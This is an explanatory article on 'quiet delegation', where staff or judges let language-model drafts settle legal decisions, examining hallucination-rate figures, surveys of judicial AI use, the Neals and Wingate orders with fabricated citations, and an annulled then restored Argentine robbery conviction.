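# Quiet delegation of consequential decisions to language models

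## How a language model's draft can come to decide a case

Quiet delegation means letting a language model's output settle a matter that a person is supposed to decide, without permission from anyone who could give it and usually without telling the people affected. Language models are programs that write text in response to instructions, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Since about 2023, judges' staff, caseworkers, officials and insurers have used them to draft rulings, reports and refusals. Usually someone reads the draft, corrects it and makes the decision, but sometimes the draft goes out as the decision without anyone reviewing it.

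A US federal judge's law clerk (a lawyer who researches and drafts for a judge) finished a memo on a legal question and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI memo cited were fake. The judge, who did not know which tool the clerk had used, described the incident for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of federal judges by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues. The fake cases did no harm because the clerk had done her own work first. If she had started with the AI memo and passed it on, the judge would have had a normal-looking memo from a trusted clerk and no particular reason to look up the cases.

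### Four questions

Whether an episode like this amounts to quiet delegation depends on four things.

- Who had the power to decide? Law, a contract or an employer gives that power to some person or body, the decision-maker. In the clerk's story it was the judge.
- What in fact fixed the outcome? A signature does not answer this. A better test is to imagine the same file with a draft that pointed the other way. If the opposite result would have gone out just as smoothly, the draft settled the matter.
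- Who had permitted the use of the model, and for what? Authorization is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to use a tool for a given task. Permission to draft is not permission to decide.
- Who knew? Supervisors, colleagues and the people affected can object only to what they know about.

Quiet delegation occurs when a person holds the power to decide, a model's output determines the result, and nobody entitled to allow this has done so. It is usually kept secret from the people affected, though it doesn't strictly have to be. It differs from honest reliance on a good draft in what would have happened if the model had drafted the opposite decision. A judge who checks the record would have caught the error and ruled the same way. In a close case, even a careful judge might have accepted either draft, so the distinction is least clear when the decision is hardest.

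### What a model does when someone asks it for a ruling

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment given all the text so far, then picking one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, including court opinions, then train it further to follow instructions and to work through a problem before answering. Its legal analysis is often good, but every fragment depends on the instruction, which is part of the text so far. A model asked for an order denying a motion will write fluent reasons for denial, and it will also write fluent reasons for granting the motion if asked to do that on the same file. If the instruction leaves the result open, the model will still choose one, and in a close case it may choose the other on a second attempt or when the instruction is worded slightly differently.

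This changes what written reasons are worth as evidence. Courts and agencies have to give reasons partly because the writing is a check on the writer. American judges speak of an opinion that "won't write", meaning that the judge had a result in mind, sat down to justify it, and couldn't. A model takes that difficulty away. The effect is easy to state in terms of probability. A well-reasoned page should shift a reader's odds that somebody weighed the case by this ratio:

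P(good reasons, if somebody weighed the case) ÷ P(good reasons, if nobody did)

When only people wrote opinions, a good opinion was unlikely unless someone had thought about the case, since faking one took nearly as much work as reasoning one out. With a language model, a good opinion becomes almost as likely when nobody has thought about the case as when somebody has, so good reasons on the page are almost no evidence that anyone did.

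The reasons may also rest on hallucinations, which are content that a model invents and presents as fact. A case citation has a rigid form (two names, a volume, a page, a year), so a model can compose a plausible one whether or not the case exists. Incentives in testing make this worse. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, points out that rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones pushes developers towards models that attempt every question.

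The firm responded with a test of factual recall that does penalize wrong answers. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in subject areas that include law, and in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right, including those it answered in part or declined to answer. Late in October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put two newer OpenAI models at 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 55% (GPT-6.2 Sol).

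The rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. Out of a hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and, at a rate of 11%, gave wrong answers to about 5 of the other 42. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 48 and a rate of 50%, which works out at about 65 right and 17 wrong. It gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. For a caseworker who cannot tell which answers are wrong, the extra right answers do not seem worth the extra errors.

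The problem is not shrinking steadily, either. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose with the next model. These figures describe recall, whereas many legal research products search a database of real cases before they write. Jaitley and colleagues note that such products can reduce the risk of fake citations, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case held, are harder to eliminate. A hurried reader is also less likely to spot these errors, because the case turns up when she looks for it.

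### Three routes from draft to decision

The simplest way for a language model's draft to decide a case is for a decision-maker with a pile of files to sign the draft on top of each one without reading it. Rubber-stamping here means approving a draft without the checks that would reveal a mistake in it. Someone who skims for typing errors is still rubber-stamping if the mistake is in the facts.

A draft can also settle a case by shaping what the reader sees, even when the reader is careful. Suppose an official must rule on a disability claim with a 300-page file, and a model's summary contains only true sentences but leaves out one specialist's letter. The official reads the summary closely, reasons well from it and refuses the claim. The summary is an upstream document, a text on which the decision rests, and checking the refusal against it won't reveal the missing letter. Even if the official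 also has the full file, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite other available evidence, adds to the risk that the letter will be overlooked.

In another case, the decision-maker already wants a result and asks the model to justify it. If the person could have justified the result unaided, it seems fair to say that nothing was delegated, since a person chose the outcome and the model only saved some typing. If they could not have, the decision stands only because of the draft, and the duty to give reasons has not worked as a check. This is the least clear-cut of the cases, and the blame is of a different kind, closer to pretext than to neglect.

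These routes combine in practice. A clerk may ask a language model for reasons supporting the result she expects her judge to want, and the judge may then sign them without reading them.

### Open automation and human clerks

Some governments openly automate decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, permits a fully automated decision where a legal provision allows it and the official would have had no discretion. The legislature had the power to authorize such a system and did so publicly, and a person who receives a decision can find out what produced it. The system may still be unfair or badly built, and people may have good grounds to fight it. In quiet delegation, by contrast, the law names a human decision-maker, and everyone outside the office assumes that this person made the decision.

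Drafting by law clerks is a harder comparison, because clerks have drafted opinions for American judges for generations, and a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread has delegated too. Lawyers complained about that long before language models. But the court hired the clerk to draft, and everybody involved knows it. The clerk has usually read the file, answers for mistakes, and can tell the judge that the result they discussed doesn't hold up. A model may also flag a weak argument, with or without being asked, but the judge never sees the warning if it appeared only on the clerk's screen. Defenders of clerks worry least about this arrangement, though it should probably worry them most, because the judge believes she is reviewing the judgment of a person she trained when that person has passed along something she did not weigh herself.

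### How common the use is

The best figures on judges come from the survey that produced the clerk's story. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 federal judges. Of these, 112 replied, only six of them from the courts of appeals. One question asked how often they used each of twelve AI tools at work. Just over 60% used at least one, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Another question asked which tasks they used AI for. Legal research was the most common, at 30%, and 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. On the same question, 4.5% ticked "inform decisions" and 1.8% ticked "make decisions".

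That last figure is two judges out of 110. Even if those who replied were typical, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 6%. The judges also weren't asked what making a decision with AI involved, so the two may have meant quite different things.

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 39.8% said their staff used it for legal research. Several did not know what their staff did with AI. A third of the judges allowed AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Without a policy, a clerk who drafts with a model has neither broken a rule nor received authorization. Use may have grown since then. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* described federal judges trying AI for jury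 instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

Worldwide figures are older and less precise. In a 2023 survey, UNESCO (2024) found that 44% of "judicial operators" used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9% said their organizations had issued guidelines or provided training. According to UNESCO's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), the sample was a little over 500 people in 96 countries and included prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44% is not a share of judges alone.

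The research firm Public First surveyed 3,335 public employees online, about 300 in each of ten countries, for its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored. The think tank ITIF (2026) reported that more than 70% of them used AI. Unapproved use is closest to quiet delegation, and most figures on it come from companies with something to sell. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reports that about 27% of government professionals admit to using unapproved tools, compared with 34% across all industries. KPMG (2025) found that half of Canadian public servants who use AI at work use publicly available tools.

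*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes civil servants who use commercial tools to draft, summarize and analyse, and who switch between these and the official tools depending on which is more convenient. The study is based on 31 interviews in eight administrations (Joint Research Centre, 2026), so it shows that the habit exists and how it works, but not how widespread it is.

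### Why delegation is harder to count

Whether someone uses AI at work is fairly simple to establish, since people can report it and employers can look for it in licences and login records. Even so, fifteen of the federal judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after saying a few questions earlier that they used some of the listed tools, three of them weekly.

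Whether a decision was delegated to a model depends on whether a different draft would have changed the result. To count such decisions, a researcher would need to know this as well as what the decision-maker read and checked, and office records rarely contain any of it. Surveys don't help much either. An official who honestly answers yes is admitting a breach of duty, and one whose view of a file came from a model's summary may sincerely believe that she decided alone. When staff use a model without saying so, the person answering the survey doesn't know there is anything to report.

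People also tend to discover these cases through an obvious error, such as a citation that the losing side's lawyer cannot find. If a draft's citations are real and its result is plausible, nobody has a reason to ask who wrote it. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. As models invent fewer citations, people will discover fewer cases this way, even if judges and officials rely on the drafts more.

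## Two US federal judges and the orders their staff drafted with AI

Lawyers uncovered the two best-documented American examples by spotting obvious errors. On 22 July 2025, lawyers in unrelated cases in New Jersey and Mississippi told two federal judges that their rulings quoted or described things that did not exist. Both judges withdrew the rulings the next day. In October, each wrote to the head of the federal courts' Administrative Office to explain that someone on his staff had used an AI tool.

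### The CorMedix opinion

Investors brought a securities suit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company, and the defendants asked Judge Julien Neals of the District of New Jersey to dismiss it. On 30 June 2025, an opinion denying that request appeared on the court's public docket, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

The defendants' lawyers objected to the opinion. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, they complained that it misquoted the defendants, attributed quotes to earlier decisions that do not contain them, and reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. The reversed outcomes matter most because they made the case law look more favorable to the opinion's result.

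Neals (2025) traced the errors to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, though he had announced the ban only orally, and the intern's law school had its own ban. Draft opinions normally go through several levels of review, including a check by software that looks up the cited cases and whose results his clerks are supposed to verify. This opinion was an early draft that reached the docket before that review.

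ChatGPT may have done more than "legal research." Research turns up cases and would not ordinarily produce quotations from the defendants, whose words a drafter would take from the filings. Perhaps the model's text went into the draft more or less directly, or perhaps somebody else made the mistakes in those quotations; Neals does not say.

He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review, but has not said how the review changed. The intern also broke the law school's policy, so doubt about the judge's rule, which a written ban removes, may not have been the problem.

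### The Mississippi restraining order

Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. On Sunday 20 July, he blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides. The Magnolia Tribune reported that the court had originally scheduled a hearing for three days later.

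According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from the sources it finds, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Arrington recounts in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026) that the resulting order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the suit, among them the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. The order quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and three other things, none of which appear in its text. It also cited sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programs because of the law.

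Both sides noticed the errors, and the state's lawyers asked for a correction after consulting the plaintiffs, who had won, according to Tallahatchie News. On 23 July, Wingate replaced the order with a version stamped as filed on 20 July, though he had signed and dated it 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The state then asked him to restore the original to the docket and explain it. He refused on 1 August, attributing the problems to "clerical errors" and writing that "No further explanation is warranted", according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

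In his October letter, Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning or the final judgment. This is hard to accept, because a judge grants a restraining order to prevent irreparable harm, and a claim that universities were already shutting programs bears directly on whether to grant one. The day after the order, the Associated Press (2025) reported that Wingate had cited the law's existing effects as one reason for siding with the plaintiffs.

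His account of the skipped steps matches Neals's almost word for word. Each judge calls his ruling "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process" and adds that it "should have never been docketed". They wrote to the same official a day apart, and they or their offices probably worked from a shared text. This isn't a sign of dishonesty, but the letters should carry less weight than two independent accounts.

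Wingate's remedies are more specific than Neals's. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches Wingate. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

### Whether anyone delegated the decision

By the judges' account, nobody delegated a decision to a language model. A staff member used an AI tool to draft an order, somebody filed the wrong document, and the court withdrew it. That would be a filing accident rather than quiet delegation.

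If nobody reviewed these drafts before they reached the docket, they fail the test of the opposite draft, because a draft that dismissed the CorMedix suit or left the Mississippi law in force would have been issued just as easily. In that limited sense, the drafts settled the matter for 23 days in New Jersey and three in Mississippi. But judges often tell a clerk the result they want before the clerk starts writing. If Neals and Wingate did so, the results were theirs, however bad the reasons.

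Neither judge says in his letter whether he had chosen the result beforehand, whether he had read the draft, or how an early draft came to be issued as a ruling of the court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes the rulings as orders "that the judges approved", which neither letter confirms. The record is fuller on authorization, at least in New Jersey, where the intern plainly had none. Wingate writes that he took "appropriate action" over his clerk's conduct but does not mention any rule that the clerk had broken.

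Wingate's replacement order kept the law blocked. On 18 August, after a hearing, he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the lawsuit ends. He wrote in that order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), that he was ruling "Upon proof". The Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi’s ban on diversity programs in public schools will remain blocked* quotes his reasons: the challenged parts of the law were too vague, treated viewpoints unequally and threatened to chill speech and academic freedom.

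So the result was probably Wingate's own by August, but that is little evidence of whether it was his own on 20 July. A judge who had made up his mind before the clerk started drafting would rule the same way again, but so, probably, would one who had taken his result from an unread draft, because reversing himself three days later would have amounted to admitting that the first order was nobody's decision. Only a different result would have distinguished the two. The same goes for CorMedix. Neals quotes a footnote from his replacement opinion admitting that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he does not mention ChatGPT in that footnote or say in his letter which way the new opinion went.

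The corrected Mississippi order is better evidence. It still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case attributed to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The citation remained even after Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that Wingate's ruling referred to cases that did not appear to exist.

The explanation about an unfinished draft does not account for the *Cousins* citation in the corrected version. Wingate signed that version after lawyers had warned him that the first was full of inventions, and looking up one case takes about a minute. Whoever made the corrections probably fixed only what the state had complained about. Wingate's October letter does not mention *Cousins*, even where he promises printouts of every cited case. If either judge rubber-stamped an order, the available evidence best supports that charge for Wingate's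 signature of 22 July, because by then a draft could no longer have slipped out unnoticed.

### Senator Grassley's reply

Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October to ask whether AI was involved. He published their answers in the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* and praised them for owning up. In a later speech on the Senate floor, he said that their explanations did not matter in the end. He argued that judges are responsible for the orders that carry their names, just as lawyers are responsible for their filings and cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

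The judges do not really dispute this. Wingate writes that it is his job to ensure the veracity of the cases he cites. The judges were explaining how the errors got out, while Grassley was saying who must answer for them, and both can be right. But the explanation matters more than Grassley allows, because the remedy depends on it. If staff filed the wrong document, the court needs better control over what reaches the docket. But adding another staff review may make a judge even less likely to read what he signs, if his failure to read it was the problem.

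Grassley also pointed out that both cases involved well-funded parties whose lawyers could challenge the orders. If the litigant had been poor or had no lawyer, "the truth may never have come to light", as the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes him. The losing side's lawyers in CorMedix took about three weeks to raise the false quotations, and a prisoner representing himself might never have had the means to do so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on a blog by law professors, advises litigants to check every adverse decision for invented material, since that costs less than an appeal. It also predicts that judges who leave much of their work to clerks will not run the checks themselves.

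### What the Fifth Circuit decided

Mississippi's officials appealed the August injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. It did not rule on whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

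The fabrications that Robinson describes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026), including the invented plaintiffs, come from the July restraining order and its corrected version. The August injunction that the Fifth Circuit threw out had already replaced both.

The panel also had ordinary legal objections to the injunction itself. The majority held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), an Associated Press report, the court thought the law does not apply to scholarly work, student groups or creative activities, and that the plaintiffs were wrong to fear a ban on discussing Martin Luther King or Juneteenth. This narrow reading weakens the argument that the law is vague or chills speech. An appeals court could have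 vacated the injunction on these grounds even if nobody in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity.

The fabrications are more directly relevant to the change of judge. The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, and has two tests for when to use it. Under one, the court asks whether the judge could set aside earlier views, and whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice without too much duplicated work. Under the other, it asks whether an outside observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that Wingate's case met both tests, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". His handling of the docket also counted against him. He had removed the original order from public view, he said, so that nobody would cite it. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the panel "lucky" that the state had attached a copy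 to a later motion.

The opinion contains little about AI. It relies, Robinson notes, on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, so it adds no finding about what the model wrote and what the clerk wrote. Smith suggests that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". That remark is an insult and does not amount to a finding that a model decided anything. Wingate's admission concerns the July draft, and his letter contains nothing about AI in the August injunction. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the opinion, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case.

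Eight months earlier, Smith had sat on a panel that fined a lawyer $2,500. As Gould explains in *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing*, the lawyer had used AI to write much or all of a brief, had not checked its invented citations, and had then given evasive answers about it. Wingate paid no fine. The state had consulted the plaintiffs before reporting the errors in his order. Much of the burden fell on them, and they must now start again before a new judge. When the panel ruled in their case, they had several weeks to seek a rehearing, and the law was to take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court denied their request.

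### Judges who use AI openly

Neals's ban disappointed some of his colleagues. It is stricter than the federal courts' interim guidance, which, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), allows experiments with AI but cautions against delegating decisions to it. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI for tasks up to and including first drafts of orders, under guidelines she wrote for her chambers. She told Bloomberg Government (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025) that judges may not realize that incoming student assistants learned to write with generative AI, and that these students may assume they can use it in chambers too.

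Judge Xavier Rodriguez, in San Antonio, encourages his staff to use AI, but they must clear any new tool with him, run the output through Microsoft Word's editing features, and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. Such rules might have stopped some of the errors of 2025 but not others.

| Error | Ruling | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations missing from the cited decisions | CorMedix | Opening each decision |
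| Motions reported as denied that courts had granted | CorMedix | Reading how each decision ended |
| False quotations from the defendants | CorMedix | The parties' filings |
| A nonexistent Fourth Circuit case | Mississippi, both versions | Any legal database |
| Phrases missing from the state law | Mississippi | The text of the law |
| Plaintiffs and defendants not in the case | Mississippi | The list of parties on the docket |
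| Declarations and campus effects with no source | Mississippi | The evidence in the record |

Rodriguez's database rule would have caught the errors about cases and statutes if someone had read the search results. It would have missed the false quotations from the defendants, the invented parties and the invented evidence, because finding those requires comparing the draft with the case file. Wingate's printouts wouldn't reveal them either. His second clerk could catch them, but only by checking the draft against the file. Word's editing features would have caught none of the errors in the table.

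Requiring staff to clear AI tools with the judge works only if they ask, and the intern in New Jersey did not. A rule permitting some AI use might have worked better there than a ban, because an intern who is allowed to use a tool has less reason to hide it. This is a guess about one student's motives, but a reviewer who knows that a passage came from ChatGPT at least knows to check the quotations.

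The judges say the problem was that unfinished drafts reached the docket, and none of Rodriguez's three rules would prevent that. Both chambers already had several levels of review, but the drafts bypassed all of them, so adding more levels would not help. A check at the point of filing would, such as a rule that nobody files an opinion until the judge has personally confirmed that version. Wingate's printouts may also help incidentally, because a draft without its stack of cases is visibly unfinished.

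Rodriguez has also tried to measure how much time AI could save chambers. He wrote 130 pages of findings in the traditional way and released them, then had an AI tool draft findings from the public filings in the same case. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. The saving may be real, but Rodriguez already knew the case thoroughly when he assessed the AI draft. A judge who started from the draft would have to find its mistakes without having spent those months with the evidence.

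Rodriguez's openness about AI has also drawn suspicion. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit questioned, in a footnote in an election case, whether he had used AI improperly in deciding it. Zeller, a technology vendor's general counsel, wrote in the post *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article Jones cited did not support the insinuation. Other judges in the circuit who draft with AI now have a reason not to disclose it.

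## An Argentine conviction annulled and then restored

Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders the day after lawyers reported the errors, so no higher court had to decide whether the orders were valid. Courts in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia, did have to decide whether a criminal judgment was valid. In October 2025, an appeal court annulled a robbery conviction after finding a chatbot's words in the judgment. Five months later, the province's highest court reversed the annulment.

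### The line above point IV

On 17 November 2023, somebody broke a window to get into a flat in the town of Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Nearby security cameras filmed a grey Renault Clio and a man in blue overalls and dark glasses. A police officer who studied the footage recognized Raúl Amelio Payalef. A forensic expert then compared the footage with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and his car. The images were too poor for a full comparison, but the expert found a strong resemblance. Payalef's defence was that he had been working in another town that day, and three witnesses supported him.

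The prosecution's case depended on the footage and the expert's report, and the defence lawyer asked the trial judge, Carlos Richeri, to throw out both. The lawyer complained that he had seen no formal record of how the police copied the footage. He also complained that the expert's report had a later date than the one in his notice of the examination, which he said had kept him from monitoring the examination.

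Richeri, who heard the case without other judges or a jury, announced a conviction at the end of the trial. His written judgment followed on 4 June 2025, with a sentence of two and a half years in prison. In point IV, he rejected both of the defence's objections. A line directly above that point's heading read, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

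Payalef's lawyer appealed on other grounds, and neither he nor the prosecutors seem to have noticed the line. The appeal judges found it while reviewing Richeri's reasons to assess the lawyer's complaints, as they explain in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that without that line they would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI. Nobody has established which tool he used, though La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) calls it "presumably ChatGPT".

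### What the province's AI rules required

Two months before the judgment, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved rules on generative AI for everyone who works in the province's courts. The court acknowledged in *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025), known as Accord 5435, that its staff were already using such tools, and it set conditions instead of banning them. Judges and staff may use AI to draft and summarize, but a qualified person must review every output before it enters a case. Users must also check the answers against reliable sources and protect confidential data, including by anonymizing it.

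The Accord lets AI help with ideas and drafts, but a person who has evaluated the particular case must make the final decision. Richeri was therefore allowed to draft with a chatbot, on conditions, but not to let it decide.

The Accord does not require judges to say in a judgment that they used AI, or to keep the instructions they typed. It also does not specify what happens to a judge who breaks the rules, or to the resulting judgment.

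### The appeal chamber's argument

The three appeal judges voted unanimously on 15 October 2025 to annul the conviction. They wrote separately, but their votes add up to one argument:

1. An AI tool produced at least part of point IV. Judge Martín Zacchino considered whether a member of staff had written the stray line, but Richeri had no subordinates, and the line is in the neutral Spanish typical of AI assistants.
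2. Point IV was essential to the conviction, because it let in the two main pieces of evidence.
3. Richeri did not record which tool he used, what he told it about the case or what he asked it to do.
4. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the tool tidied up his reasoning or supplied it, so neither the defence nor an appeal court can trace how he reached his conclusion. The missing citations make this worse, because they would have shown where the arguments came from.
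5. Richeri did not review the text properly, or he would have noticed the line before he signed.
6. The provincial constitution obliges judges to give reasons, and the code of criminal procedure does not accept dogmatic assertions in their place. The code also forbids judges to delegate their function.
7. Reasons of unknown origin are no better than dogmatic assertions, so a conviction that rests on them is void.

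The chamber annulled the conviction because of doubt about what had happened, without finding that a chatbot had decided anything. Estefanía thought the evidence pointed to a probability of delegation. Zacchino accepted that an assistant could properly "re-edit" a text, but thought it impossible to tell whether this one had done more. Judge Hernán Dal Verme wrote that Richeri might have wanted better prose or might have delegated outright, and that the chamber lacked the power to determine which. He also asked whether the tool had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, which might have biased its answer on whether the evidence was valid.

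Some of the premises are weaker than others. The Accord contains no duty to record AI use, so Estefanía had to derive one from the principles of transparency and supervision. The code's ban on delegation also fits the case poorly. One of the articles she cites concerns passing a matter to another authority, and the other voids what a judge delegates to subordinate officials or employees. A chatbot is not an authority, an official or an employee, so the chamber applied the rule beyond its wording, though perhaps as its drafters would have wanted.

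The premise about poor review is much better supported, and the best evidence for it is in a footnote. Point IV refers to the video as evidence "presented and played", but Zacchino points out that the prosecutors never played it at the trial. Richeri presided over that trial, so if he had read point IV with any attention, he should have known that he had never watched the video in court. A stray line above a heading is easier to miss. The mistake also concerned the evidence that the defence wanted excluded.

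Zacchino also noted that Richeri had opened the judgment by promising plain language, so that the accused could understand how he reached the decision and challenge it. Richeri's reasoning on point IV, however, traces back to a chat that nobody else has seen.

The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge. Prosecutors could not show the video they had failed to play at the first trial, and a new sentence could not exceed the old one. These terms would have helped Payalef considerably, which may explain why the prosecutors fought the ruling.

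### The Superior Tribunal's reversal

Two prosecutors took the case to the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the court that had written the Accord. On 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court reversed the annulment and cancelled the new trial.

The Tribunal first considered what an appeal court may examine. A judge reaches a conclusion by reading, consulting precedents, talking to colleagues and using tools, "technological or not". This is all part of his deliberation, which the code makes secret. His deliberation becomes legally relevant only through the reasons he states, and the appeal court's job is to decide whether those reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. He does not have to account for the materials he used or discarded, because such a duty would threaten his independence. In the Tribunal's view, the chamber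 should have accepted that the decision and its reasons belonged to the judge who signed them.

The Tribunal then held that judges have an official duty to follow the Accord's AI rules, but that a breach does not by itself void a judgment. The code contains a closed list of grounds for annulment, and an accord on how judges should work cannot add to it.

Under the code, annulment requires a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to one of the parties. The chamber had inferred a violation because nobody could reconstruct how Richeri wrote point IV. The Tribunal replied that this did not prove a tool had replaced his judgment, and that uncertainty about how a judge produced a decision is no basis for annulling it. It found neither a violation nor concrete harm in Payalef's case, though it did not go through the contents of point IV or mention the error about the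 video.

The two courts gave the Accord different force because they used it for different purposes. The chamber treated it as a standard for judging whether Richeri had met his constitutional duty to give reasons. On that approach, ignoring the Accord undermines the reasons themselves. The Tribunal treated it as a code of conduct that could be enforced against the judge but was not grounds for annulling his judgment. The Tribunal had some basis for saying what the Accord meant, since four of the five judges who signed the ruling had also signed the Accord, and the fifth had attended that meeting online.

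A court in another province has since ruled similarly on lawyers' use of AI. In August 2026, the criminal appeals chamber in Morón, near Buenos Aires, considered an appeal in which a lawyer had left pieces of a chatbot conversation, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026). The chamber held that AI use is not in itself a ground for nullity and that the consequences depend on the quality of the complaints and on whether anyone suffered harm.

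### Did the chatbot settle the outcome?

Richeri's oral verdict is the best evidence on this. At the end of the trial, he told the parties that Payalef was guilty and, as Dal Verme quotes him, that he had found the two disputed pieces of evidence valid. The written reasons came later. A draft of point IV that accepted the defence's objections could not have been issued as easily as one that rejected them, because it would have contradicted the oral verdict. The judge in charge of the preliminary stage had also rejected the complaint about the report's date before the trial began.

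Unless Richeri consulted the tool before the verdict, he probably decided the outcome himself and then used a model to write or rewrite the justification. That is less alarming than a chatbot convicting someone, but it means he may never have tested his conclusion by writing out the reasons himself.

Dal Verme checked whether the oral verdict could save the judgment. It couldn't, because Richeri had announced his conclusion on the two objections without explaining it. A few sentences of explanation in court might have been enough. They would have taken almost no effort, and would also have shown that he had a reason of his own before any draft existed.

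Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, is harsher on Richeri, arguing that the leftover line proved the judge exercised no critical control. This goes too far, because Richeri could have read the text carefully in the chat window and then pasted it without looking again. The error about the video makes a careful reading unlikely, but it does not rule out a hurried one.

### Reviewing reasons or how they were produced

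Both courts would presumably void a judgment if somebody proved that a chatbot had made the decision, since the constitution guarantees trial by a legally appointed judge. They disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a chatbot made it. The chamber counts that doubt against the judgment if the judge could have prevented it by keeping a record. The Tribunal lets the judgment stand unless somebody proves that the judge did not do his job.

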